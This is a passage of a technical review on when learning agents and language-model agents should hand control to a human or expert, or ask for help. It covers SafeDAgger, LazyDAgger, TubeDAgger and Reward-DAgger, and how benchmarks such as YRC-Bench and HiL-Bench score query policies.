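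Driving researchers usually call handover time "takeover time". *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, defines it as the interval from the car's request to the start of manual driving. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* cites an average reaction time of about 2.7 seconds. In its own tests, two real cars warned the driver only about half a second before leaving their lane. A driver who relied on these warnings would typically take control about two seconds too late.

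Switching also adds to the expert's burden. ThriftyDAgger's measure of burden counts only switches to human control, but Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, count switches in both directions:

L × (number of switches) + (number of expert actions),

where L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each come to 20L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions come to 4L + 20. With L = 5, the burden is 120 in the first case and 40 in the second, although the expert performs 20 actions in both.

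A designer can also add penalties for switching and for human control to the agent's objective. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) describes a driving system with both penalties. It learned to leave light traffic to the machine and heavy traffic to the human. When both penalties were zero, it switched to the human more often in heavy traffic.

### Two thresholds instead of one

SafeDAgger uses the same threshold to hand over control and to take it back. If the score keeps crossing that threshold, control passes back and forth between the agent and the expert. The table shows five steps under two rules.

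| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| One threshold at 0.50 | agent | expert | agent | expert | agent |
| Take over at 0.50, return at 0.35 | agent | expert | expert | expert | agent |

The single threshold causes four switches and has the expert act for two steps, so its burden is 4L + 2. The pair causes two switches and has the expert act for three steps, so its burden is 2L + 3. The pair has the lower burden if a switch takes longer than half an action. Engineers call the gap between the thresholds hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

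LazyDAgger adds such a gap to SafeDAgger and makes two other changes. While the expert is in control, the expert's actions are available, so LazyDAgger compares them directly with the agent's proposed actions instead of using the classifier's prediction. It returns control only when the difference is below the lower threshold. It also adds random noise to the expert's actions, which exposes the agent to more situations.

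On three simulated movement tasks, LazyDAgger made 46% to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger, and the trained agents performed at least as well. LazyDAgger also placed less burden on the expert at any L on HalfCheetah, but only above L = 4.3 on Walker2D and L = 7.6 on Ant. SafeDAgger may therefore be the better choice when switching adds little burden, as can be the case when the expert is a program.

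Hoque and colleagues also tested the switching rules on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a cloth. The robot had finished learning but could still ask a person for help. It succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with LazyDAgger's rule, 2 with SafeDAgger's and none without help. LazyDAgger's rule needed 21 switches and 43 human actions, while SafeDAgger's needed 53 switches and 34 human actions. In both failures with LazyDAgger's rule, the robot did not ask for help although its action was far from what the person would have done. A rule for returning control cannot prevent such failures.

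These cloth tests used the same value for both thresholds and no added noise. The improvement therefore came from checking the real difference before returning control, and it isn't evidence that a gap between the thresholds helps. In the simulated movement tasks, performance and burden were also less sensitive to the lower threshold than to the upper one.

### When the agent should resume

LazyDAgger's return rule can keep the expert in control for too long if the agent and expert would solve the same problem differently. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) tested an adapted version on a two-armed robot opening a box, with the box moved by 5 cm in ten runs and left in place in ten others. The rule caught 40% of the failures but never correctly returned control, because the actions the robot proposed during the recovery stayed far from the operator's. It also interrupted eight of the ten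 runs that needed no help.

AutoIntervene instead scores the camera images and the robot's next proposed movements by comparing them with recordings of successful runs. The robot asks for help if either score is among the worst 5% from held-out expert demonstrations, and resumes only if neither is among the worst 30%. Both decisions require two consecutive checks. While the robot is in control, the method looks only at nearby stages of the task. During a takeover, it searches whole recordings because the operator may have moved the task forward. AutoIntervene made every switch correctly in the box test.

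On seven real tasks, two rounds of training with AutoIntervene raised average success from 31% to 80%, using 123 seconds of operator control per task. When operators decided for themselves when to take control and when to return it, success reached 69% with 180 seconds of control. Ten additional full demonstrations took about 466 seconds and led to 56% success. Tang and Zhi argue that operators often kept control after the robot had recovered, which filled the training data with steps the robot could already do.

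An agent can switch language models almost instantly, but the new model has to continue work it did not begin. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a cheaper and a stronger model partway through software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When the stronger model took over with the full history, it recovered only 47% of the quality gap between two Claude models and 36% of the gap between two GPT models. When it received the edited files but not the history, it recovered 64% and 84%.

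When the stronger Claude model took over from the cheaper one with the full history, the cost was $1.61 per task. Starting again with the stronger model would have cost $0.90 and solved more tasks. The history did help when a cheaper model took over from a stronger one. For Claude, the cheaper model kept 50% of the quality gap with the full history and 28% without it. For GPT, it kept 79% and 53%. The right moment to switch therefore depends partly on what the next model will receive.

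### Predicting a disagreement one second ahead

An agent can allow for handover time by asking before the problem starts. Zhang and Cho trained a version of SafeDAgger's classifier to predict whether the agent would deviate from the expert one second later. Their simulator ran at 30 steps per second, so the label for each image depends on the deviation about 30 steps later. Suppose the agent steers correctly on a straight road but will turn too little at the bend ahead. The one-second version should classify the current state as unsafe, while the ordinary classifier should classify it as safe.

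The paper reports a single run with "a similar trend" and gives no figures, so it is unclear how much less accurate the earlier warning is. Predicting ahead is difficult partly because the future depends on who is driving. If the expert drove during the recording, the image one second later shows where the expert steered the car, but the agent might have steered it elsewhere. One second is also well short of the 2.7 seconds that drivers need on average to take over.

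### Handing over where the difficulty begins

During training, the moment of handover also determines what the expert demonstrates. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses which runs get help separately from when the expert takes over. After a handover, the expert finishes the run, and that part becomes training data.

To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers used a simulated task in which a robot opens a drawer, then grasps and places an object. The object lay at an unfamiliar angle, so the grasp was the difficult part. The expert took over at one of six fixed steps, and the researchers retrained a separate copy of the same robot model on the demonstrations from each step. Every copy trained on the same number of expert actions. The robot succeeded in 42% of test runs when the expert had taken over immediately, and in 78% when the expert had waited until step 80.

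For example, suppose a run takes 150 actions, the difficult part is actions 101 to 130, and the training budget is 3,000 expert actions.

| Expert takes over | Length of each demonstration | Demonstrations | Difficult actions recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 150 | 20 | 600 |
| After action 90 | 60 | 50 | 1,500 |
| After action 120 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |

The latest takeover records more of the difficult actions than the earliest, but it misses the first 20. Zhao and colleagues measure the share of expert actions that cover the difficult part. In this example, the shares are 20%, 50% and 33%.

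TimelyDAgger tries to detect automatically when the robot should ask for help. It monitors the features that pass from the robot model's vision-language part to the part that generates actions. From successful demonstrations, it learns the main directions in which these features vary. Its score measures how much of the current features lies outside those directions, and the robot asks for help when the score exceeds a threshold.

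After each takeover, the method uses the expert's first few actions to adjust this threshold:

- If the expert reverses the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, so the threshold falls.
- If there is no reversal and the robot would have acted much as the expert did, the request probably came too early, so the threshold rises.
- In all other cases, the threshold stays the same.

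The main tests covered 11 simulated tasks and three robot models, in 15 combinations. Each method again had the same budget of expert actions. The baselines included Diff-DAgger, which monitors the agent's training loss. The table shows averages over the 15 combinations.

| Source of expert data | Share covering the difficult part | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TimelyDAgger | 53% | 70% |
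| Diff-DAgger | 38% | 52% |
| Complete demonstrations | 37% | 49% |
| Takeover triggered by failure | 34% | 47% |

TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations. But the methods could also differ in which runs they selected, so only the drawer experiment, which covered a single task, isolates timing. The failure-triggered rule stood in for human supervisors, who might step in sooner. TimelyDAgger also did best on a real robot that plugged in a cable, although the researchers reported selected sequences of 30 trials.

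### Asking when progress stops

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, use a general model that watches a robot's camera images, reads its instructions and estimates its progress from 0 to 1. The robot asks for help in either of two situations:

- **Progress drops:** over the last 75 steps, the estimates fall almost continuously and end at least 0.05 below their peak.
- **Progress stalls:** over the last 225 steps, the estimates show no upward trend.

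The method measures the trend with a rank correlation, which is 1 for a steady rise and −1 for a steady fall. Five estimates that fall steadily from 0.600 to 0.598 have a correlation of −1, just like five that fall steadily from 0.60 to 0.50. The minimum drop of 0.05 prevents a request for help in the first case.

Waiting for a clear trend makes the detector more accurate but slower. On one simulated task, the earliest average request came 22% of the way through the maximum run time at 90% accuracy, and 39% of the way through at 95%. With a maximum of 40 seconds, the difference is almost seven seconds. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failing runs detected and the share of successful runs left alone. The times include the period before anything went wrong, because Li and colleagues found it hard to label exactly when each failure began.

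Simulated experiments compared Reward-DAgger with five other detectors on four household tasks. After three rounds of training, with 3,000 expert actions per round, Reward-DAgger's agents had the highest success rate on two tasks and were competitive on the others. A further experiment used the same settings on a real robot arm, with people as experts and two rounds of 1,500 actions. The table shows how often the robot succeeded without help, with 20 attempts for each result.

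| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

The return on human effort is the success rate with help available, divided by 1 plus the share of runs with a takeover. A system that succeeds 90% of the time with takeovers in 40% of runs scores 0.90/1.40 ≈ 0.64. After the final round, Reward-DAgger averaged 0.66 over the four real tasks, compared with 0.59 for Diff-DAgger and 0.51 for ThriftyDAgger, whose novelty and risk scores often interrupted successful runs. The measure does not account for the length of each takeover. For the real tasks, a person only judged whether the expert could still have rescued the run, without attempting the rescue.

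An agent using Reward-DAgger can't ask for help until there is evidence of a failure. In simulation, the rule for stalled progress needs more than 11 seconds of observations. That delay may be acceptable when a robot keeps missing a block, but not when it is about to drop a glass.

### Leaving the region of expert runs

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) computes, before training, where the expert is likely to be at each time step of a run. These regions form a tube around the expert's trajectories, with a center and a boundary at each step. The agent may act differently from the expert as long as it stays well inside the tube. It hands over control when its distance from the center exceeds a certain fraction of the tube's radius, and takes control back when the distance falls below a smaller fraction.

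For example, if the tube has a radius of 2 meters at some moment and the fractions are 0.8 and 0.5, the expert takes over when the agent is more than 1.6 meters from the center, and the agent resumes control once it is back within 1 meter of the center. The method needs no disagreement classifier, so nothing has to be retrained when the agent changes.

Lemmel and colleagues compared it with LazyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger on four simulated control tasks, with a trained program as the expert. The table gives the trained agent's reward and, in brackets, the average number of switches before the agent could do the task alone.

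| Task | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8,013 (242) | 8,066 (220) | 7,740 (187) |
| HalfCheetah | 10,197 (536) | 10,790 (109) | 9,135 (84) |
| Double pendulum | 8,651 (2,327) | 8,666 (0) | 9,360 (0) |
| Single pendulum | 1,000 (1,426) | 1,000 (284) | 1,000 (32) |

TubeDAgger needed the fewest switches or tied for the fewest, but its agents earned less reward on Ant and HalfCheetah. The size of the reduction in switches is uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives different counts, although TubeDAgger has the fewest on all four tasks there too. On Ant, for example, the appendix lists 10 switches for TubeDAgger and 171.5 for LazyDAgger.

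Lemmel and colleagues present the method as needing no tuning for each task, but their results depend on the fractions. With fractions of 0.9 and 1, the HalfCheetah agent's median reward was below zero when the tube covered only the agent's observations. If the tube is too narrow, the expert does nearly everything, and if it is too wide, the agent stops asking before it has learned enough. The method must also track how far into the run the agent is, so a robot that pauses for two seconds in a safe position might ask for help because the expert would have moved on by then.

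### When rescuing and teaching need different timing

Lei and Huang note that handing a run to the expert late may leave little chance of recovery, while doing so immediately gives up the savings from using a cheaper model. On simulated household tasks, letting a stronger language model take over at points a teacher had marked often rescued runs that the cheaper model had failed, but nearby points could work as well. On 274 of these tasks, choosing when to hand over separately for each run solved 159, while handing over at a fixed step solved 137 at similar cost.

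An early takeover can be a poor way to teach an agent, even when it guarantees success. TimelyDAgger assumed that its simulated expert could finish the task from any of the tested takeover points. Taking over immediately would therefore have completed the drawer task as reliably as waiting until step 80, but it led to a much less capable agent. An expert could protect the run by taking over early and improve the data by keeping only the difficult part for training, but would still spend time on the easy part.

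Taking over too late is bad for both purposes. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* gives the example of a robot that veers off its path and towards a tree. If the expert steps in just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid the tree but not to stay on the path. In a simulated humanoid task with equal amounts of expert data, agents trained with HG-DAgger earned a reward of 4,165 when the expert took over promptly, 3,714 after average delays and 3,343 after long ones.

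Training can make up for some of this delay, but only in later versions of the agent. In the same paper, human experts rated each takeover afterwards, from 1 (a response to a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The method used these ratings to learn which earlier actions to discourage. On a simulated highway, the resulting agent crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger.

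## How query policies are tested

A proper test of a query policy has the agent, the expert and the policy carry out the task together. A classifier's accuracy does not measure whether its queries improve performance on the task or are worth the expert's time. An accurate classifier may still miss the few disagreements that lead to a crash. Recordings also omit the effects of the queries. If the expert takes the wheel at one bend, the car may enter the next bend from a position not found in any recording.

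A test of a query policy has to weigh task success against how much help the policy uses, because a policy that always asks a good expert will usually succeed most often.

### How the price changes the ranking

In an invented example, the expert alone earns a reward of 10 over a 100-step task, and the agent alone earns 4. Policy A gives the expert 60 of the steps and earns 9. Policy B gives the expert 20 and earns 7. Each expert step carries a penalty equal to a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step, which is 0.1. At α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.05 per expert step. The last three columns show the reward after subtracting the penalties.

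| Policy | Expert steps | Reward | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 100 | 10 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| A | 60 | 9 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| B | 20 | 7 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Never ask | 0 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Always asking is best up to α = 0.25, policy A is best between 0.25 and 0.5, and policy B is best above 0.5. A test at a single value of α would show only which policy is best at that value.

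Dividing the gain by the cost of asking can rank the worse policy higher. *StarBench* (2025), a test in which a language model fights battles in a role-playing game and can ask for one hint before each, measures the performance gained per unit cost of asking. By this measure, B gains 3 from 20 expert steps, or 0.15 per step, while A gains 5 from 60, or 0.08 per step. B has the better ratio whatever the value of α, even though A is the better policy when α is below 0.5. Jiang and colleagues report progress per alert for their tunnel robot, which has the same limitation, but they also report the total area explored. Ask-F1, the measure in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, scores the questions themselves and doesn't include the cost of asking.

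### Random queries at the same rate

A policy can also earn more simply because the expert does more of the work. To check whether it picks good moments to ask, a test should compare it with a random policy that asks equally often. If the reward for each step depended only on who acted, a random policy in the example would earn 4 + 6p, where p is the expert's share of the steps. That is 7.6 at A's rate and 5.2 at B's, so A's timing adds 1.4 and B's adds 1.8. B chooses its moments better, although it earns less in total. In a real task, the random policy's reward has to be measured by running it, because a single expert step may free a stuck agent, or the agent may immediately undo that step.

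The actual query rates have to match, not just the planned ones. In ARIA's customer-service tests, for example, the random rule asked for help less often than ARIA did, so some of ARIA's lead there may come from the extra advice.

When the expert takes control, comparing a policy with a random rule may be unfair even if both use the same number of expert steps. In a 100-step task, a random rule that gives the expert control at each step with probability 0.2 uses about 20 expert steps and changes who is in control about 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 32 times. A policy with two ten-step takeovers also uses 20 expert steps but switches at most four times. If the expert needs a moment to adjust after each switch, the random rule will do badly for reasons unrelated to when it asks. A better baseline would start takeovers at random moments but match their lengths to those of the policy under test.

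The random rule can also be given whatever rate of asking earns it the highest reward after subtracting penalties for asking. This comparison tests whether a more complicated method is worth using at all, but not whether it picks better moments to ask at a given rate.

### YRC-Bench

*YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, presents a benchmark for query policies. YRC stands for "yield and request control". At each step, the query policy decides whether the agent or the expert acts, so it also decides when the agent takes back control.

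The agent and its query policy are trained without the expert. The expert and a new set of tasks are introduced only in the test. The query policy can use the agent's observations and internal features, but not the expert's. Danesh and colleagues drew the 19 environments from three existing collections. The last column shows the average share of the expert's reward that the agent earned alone on the new tasks.

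| Collection | Environments | Example of the change from training to test | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (grid puzzles) | 3 | from a 5×5 grid with a locked door to an 8×8 one | 23% |
| Procgen (video games) | 11 | from easy levels to hard ones | 32% |
| CLIPort (robot arm) | 5 | from familiar objects to new shapes and colors | 45% |

The experts are programs. For the puzzles and games, the researchers trained the experts on the test tasks until they stopped improving. The robot tasks came with hand-written experts.

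The reward for each step is

r = R(s, a) − α · R̄ · 1{the expert acts},

where R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward and R̄ is the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks. At α = 1, handing every step to the expert therefore earns about zero. The formula in an early version of the paper leaves out the last factor. Taken literally, it would charge for every step, whoever acted, so asking would cost nothing extra.

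The documentation for duo-ai, a software package for the same problem, includes the factor in *Problem setting*. In a sample run in *Train a Coordination Policy*, the average reward was 7.58 before charges and 7.07 after them. The expert acted in 18% of about 63 steps, or roughly 11, so the charge was about 0.045 per expert step. Without the factor, all 63 steps would have been charged, subtracting about 2.8 instead of 0.51.

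### One score for all prices

YRC-Bench combines the results at different query penalties into one number. It measures the average reward after penalties at six values of α, from 1/6 to 1 in equal steps, and takes the area under the curve through these points. To estimate the uncertainty, it draws 256 of the 1,600 recorded runs at each value of α, calculates the area, and repeats this 1,000 times.

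In the invented example, policy A's reward after costs falls from 8 at α = 1/6 to 3 at α = 1. The area under this curve is its average height times its width, or 5.5 × 5/6 ≈ 4.58. Policy B scores 4.86, a policy that always asks scores 3.47, and one that never asks scores 3.33.

This score is less informative than its range of prices suggests. The benchmark judges each candidate policy over all the prices at once, so a policy's threshold doesn't change with α. The expected reward of a fixed policy therefore falls in a straight line as the price rises, and the area is always 5/6 of the expected reward at the middle price, α = 7/12 ≈ 0.58. Apart from sampling noise, the area ranks fixed policies exactly as a test at that one price would. In the example, someone whose expert costs only α = 0.1 should always ask, but the area ranks that policy third out of four. To reward methods that adapt to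 the price, a benchmark would have to let the designer choose a new threshold for each α.

The value of α also determines how strong the simplest baselines are. At the middle value, 7/12, always asking keeps 5/12 (42%) of the expert's reward, so it beats never asking wherever the agent alone earns less than that. Judging by the averages in the table, this is typical of the puzzles and games but not of the robot tasks.

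### Rehearsing the test without the expert

A designer choosing a threshold for YRC-Bench can't try it under test conditions because the expert and the new tasks are unavailable. Danesh and colleagues instead simulate those conditions, using the trained agent as the expert.

| Role | In the test | In the rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | trained agent | weakened agent |
| Expert | real expert | trained agent |
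| Tasks | new tasks | training tasks |

The weakened agent learns in the same way as the trained one, but with less training. It learns from 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for the robot tasks, and gets half as much training for the puzzles and games. The trained agent is much better than the weakened one on the training tasks, just as the real expert is much better than the trained agent on new tasks. The designer tests every candidate threshold in this simulated setup and keeps the one with the largest area under the curve.

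Ideally, the weakened agent does as badly in the rehearsal as the trained agent will do in the test. If the trained agent earns 10 on its training tasks and will earn 3 on the new ones, the weakened agent should earn about 3 on the training tasks. Danesh and colleagues accepted a weakened agent that earned up to five times the ideal amount, as long as it earned no more than half of what the trained agent earned on the same tasks. In this example, one that earned 5 would pass. They excluded several environments that didn't meet these conditions, so the published results come from settings that suit the method.

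The rehearsal also requires an estimate of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues call this a minimal assumption, since nobody could predict test results without some knowledge of the test, but a designer still needs at least a small trial under the new conditions. The weakened agent may also fail differently from the trained one. It makes mistakes because it lacks practice, and may be visibly unsure, whereas the trained agent may be confident in habits that no longer work because the tasks have changed.

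### Results in 19 environments

The early version of the study covered more than 2,600 policies from 23 methods, while a later version reports ten methods in the same number of environments. The difference probably comes from how the researchers counted methods. They tried seven combinations of inputs for Deep SVDD, the detector of unfamiliar inputs, and seven for a reference policy that had access to the test conditions. Adding five confidence scores and four simple rules gives 23. Counting Deep SVDD once and leaving out the reference policy gives ten.

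No method had the highest average score in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Many of the differences were small, so this doesn't necessarily mean that each environment needs its own method. When Danesh and colleagues compared the confidence scores as a group with Deep SVDD, the confidence scores did better in one environment, Deep SVDD did better in two, and the two tied in the other 16. The researchers suggest using the confidence scores in most cases because they need less computation.

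The random rule beat Deep SVDD in several environments. Its query rate was tuned in the same rehearsal as the other methods' thresholds, not set to match Deep SVDD's rate. The two may therefore have asked for help at different rates, so the result doesn't prove that Deep SVDD's timing was no better than chance. It is still a reason to try random queries before building a detector.

Danesh and colleagues also report that the methods using the rehearsal collectively did better than the others in 14 of 19 environments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because seven of the ten methods used the rehearsal. The other three were always asking, never asking, and tossing a coin at each step. If the count refers to the best method in each environment, and all ten were equally likely to be best, one of the seven would be best in about 13 environments by chance.

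### Better candidates or better selection?

A more informative experiment divides each method into a proposer, which generates candidate policies, such as 11 thresholds on a confidence score, and a validator, which chooses one of them. A method can fail because none of its candidates is good or because it picks the wrong one. Danesh and colleagues replaced each part with an ideal version to see which was limiting the methods' performance.

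The ideal validator measured every candidate's true performance in the test. It improved results little in most environments, and the main exceptions were the video games bossfight and coinrun. The rehearsal had therefore usually picked a threshold about as good as the best one available, which is much better evidence for the rehearsal than the 14 wins.

The ideal proposer used reinforcement learning on the test tasks, with the real expert, to train neural networks as query policies. It improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. The same kind of training produced the reference policies. On a robot box-packing task, even the weakest reference policy scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best ordinary method. On the other four robot tasks, the reference policies were ahead by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task.

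Danesh and colleagues conclude that the ordinary methods consider too narrow a range of policies. The experiment partly supports this, since even the best of the 11 thresholds could not match a network that used many features of a situation. But the ideal proposer also practiced on the test tasks with the expert, which no real method would be able to do. The study doesn't show how much of the gain a network could achieve without that practice. The researchers warn that richer policies could overfit the rehearsal, which may then be too unreliable to use for choosing among them.

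The simple scores came close to the reference policies in three environments: the locked-door puzzle, a climbing game, and a grid where the agent has to find a gap in a field of lava. In the lava grid, a wrong step ends the run. Danesh and colleagues think this danger makes confident moves unusually easy to tell from uncertain ones.

The reference policy is useful as an upper bound on performance, but producing it took about four fifths of the study's computing time. Danesh and colleagues chose it over human judgment because people find it hard to tell exactly when an AI agent needs help.

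### Do simulated experts give the right ranking?

YRC-Bench's simulated experts are always available and respond immediately. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that real people are more variable and have biases that these programs lack. A simulated expert can still be good enough for a benchmark if testing with it ranks the methods in the same order as testing with real people would.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this for robots that learn from human takeovers. Four people supervised six learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, which made 48 training runs. The researchers ranked the algorithms by their final success rates, then repeated the training with three simulated supervisors:

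- One was likely to step in when the robot had made too little recent progress.
- One stepped in when the robot's current action was poor.
- One stepped in at random, as often as people did.

The three supervisors differed mainly in when they stepped in, because they all gave the same kind of imperfect help. Their corrections came from a partly trained program that succeeded in about 50% to 70% of its own attempts, and each takeover lasted about as long as a typical human one.

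The measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of algorithms and d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With six algorithms, swapping two neighbors gives 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.94. The supervisor that watched for progress scored exactly 1, and the other two agreed less well with the human ranking.

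Testing with the wrong supervisor would have led to different conclusions about which algorithm to use. HG-DAgger, which copies the expert's corrections, looked better with the supervisor that reacted to poor actions. HIL, which stores the corrections alongside the robot's own experience for reinforcement learning, looked worse with that supervisor and better with random takeovers.

A perfect match is unlikely to be luck, since six algorithms can be ordered in 720 ways. But the human ranking comes from only four people and two tasks, and a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between algorithms. Lack of progress only weakly predicted individual takeovers, so a simulated person may be useful for comparing algorithms even if it doesn't step in at exactly the right moments.

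Test results also depend on the quality of the simulated help. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the skill of the program that made the corrections. When the program always succeeded, most algorithms learned well and HG-DAgger was competitive. With weaker help, their own method, which treats corrections only as hints, performed best, and much of its advantage would have been missed in a benchmark with perfect experts.

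The study doesn't apply directly to YRC-Bench, where the agent decides when to ask and so needs no model of human timing. Its lesson about the quality of help is more relevant, because YRC-Bench's experts are all highly competent and a policy that asks often might lose its lead with a less reliable expert.

Jiang and colleagues took a step towards checking this by testing their robot's alerts with two kinds of simulated operator, one based on experts and one on novices. The full method explored more ground than the simpler methods with both kinds of operator. However, how much each of the two extra predictions the network learned to make helped depended on the kind of operator. A designer who tested with only one kind could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which prediction to keep.

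### Costs that a query count leaves out

YRC-Bench applies the same penalty to every expert step, which Danesh and colleagues list as a limitation. A realistic penalty would depend on how long the help takes, what the expert was doing before, and how good the help is.

Counting requests for help ignores how long the help lasts. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. Their method needed 17 human takeovers during training, 53% fewer than the baseline's 36. But the share of steps under human control fell by only 28%, from 25.2% to 18.1%, because takeovers lasted longer on average.

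Even when the answer is short, the expert has to spend time reading to understand the situation. ThriftyDAgger's measure of burden adds the same delay for each switch, whether the expert glances at a gripper or reads through an hour of an agent's work. For language models, reading also costs money, which is probably part of why handing a software task to a stronger Claude model with the full history cost more than starting again.

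Interruptions can burden people more than the work they bring. In ThriftyDAgger's card-game study, SafeDAgger required 31% more human actions than ThriftyDAgger but interrupted participants almost three times as often, and they found 46% fewer pairs of cards when working with it. Both duo-ai and LazyDAgger's measure of burden account for interruptions by adding a separate penalty each time control changes hands.

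Because experts get tired, the value of a query depends on how many came before it. If fatigue raises the expert's error rate in the earlier break-even example from 2% to 6%, the threshold for asking rises from 7% to 11%. Short studies, such as the tunnel robot's ten-minute sessions, provide little evidence of how people respond to alerts at the end of a working day.

Expert error is the easiest of these costs to measure in a simulator. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a reference model to estimate that the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. In 83% of takeovers, the robot progressed more slowly than it would have under the reference model's control. These figures may somewhat understate the participants' ability, because they steered with a simplified controller. The reference model may also undervalue a workable alternative, such as grasping an object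 from the other side.

Errors like these can change which policy is better. If the expert's mistakes reduced the benefit of help by a fifth in the invented example, policy A would earn 8 before query penalties instead of 9, and policy B would earn 6.4 instead of 7. B would then overtake A at α = 0.4 instead of 0.5, so a test with a perfect expert would wrongly rank A above B when α is between those values.

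## Whether language-model agents ask at the right time

ARIA and HiSentinel decide when another model should get help. In products such as the programming agent Claude Code, the model doing the work also decides when to call a tool that asks the user a question. Its query policy is a by-product of training, modified by its instructions, so testing is the only way to discover it.

### Tasks with details missing

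*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which the company Scale AI released in April 2026, contains 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks. In the database tasks, the agent has to write a query that answers a question about the data. Specialists removed or obscured three to five details in each task, 1,131 in total. The researchers call these details blockers, because the agent can't finish the task correctly without them. There are three types:

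- **Missing information (42%):** a question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick.
- **Ambiguous requests (36%):** a question concerns "countries in the Middle East", and people disagree about which countries those are.
- **Contradictory information (22%):** a question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

To prevent agents from guessing the answers, reviewers rejected any blocker that a common default, such as three retries, would resolve. A task qualified only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model passed it reliably when given all the details.

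Most blockers only become visible while the agent is working. An agent may not realize that "overall rating" is ambiguous until it opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. Given the task description and the question tool, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers with access to the database, but only 11% without it. An agent therefore can't rely only on questions it asks at the start.

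A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulates a person answering the agent's questions. It compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the model gives the missing detail. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". It treats very broad questions as irrelevant, and if a question covers two blockers, it answers for only one. In a check against human judgments, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, but it rejected 9% of the relevant ones.

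### Ask-F1

The benchmark scores questions with two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50 = 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80/0.88 = 14.5%. The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%. If the agent had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would be 80%.

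Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight however burdensome a question is, so it can favor the wrong agent. In a task with four blockers, an agent that resolves two of them with two questions scores 67%. A second agent that resolves all four with 12 questions scores 50%, yet only the second can complete the task. The second agent is better unless the burden of its eight wasted questions outweighs the value of finishing the task.

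The score also doesn't depend on when the agent asks, so an agent that asks after building on a wrong guess gets as much credit as one that asks first. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examines timing in a related setting, where a fault in the computing environment blocks a coding agent. It identifies when the agent has enough evidence of the fault, then distinguishes agents that keep trying after that point from agents that hand over the task before it.

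### What the 2026 models missed

In the table, a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Passed, all details given | Passed, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
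| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

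These figures come from the paper's main table. The paper's text gives slightly different figures, 38% on database tasks and 12% on coding, for the best model when it had to ask.

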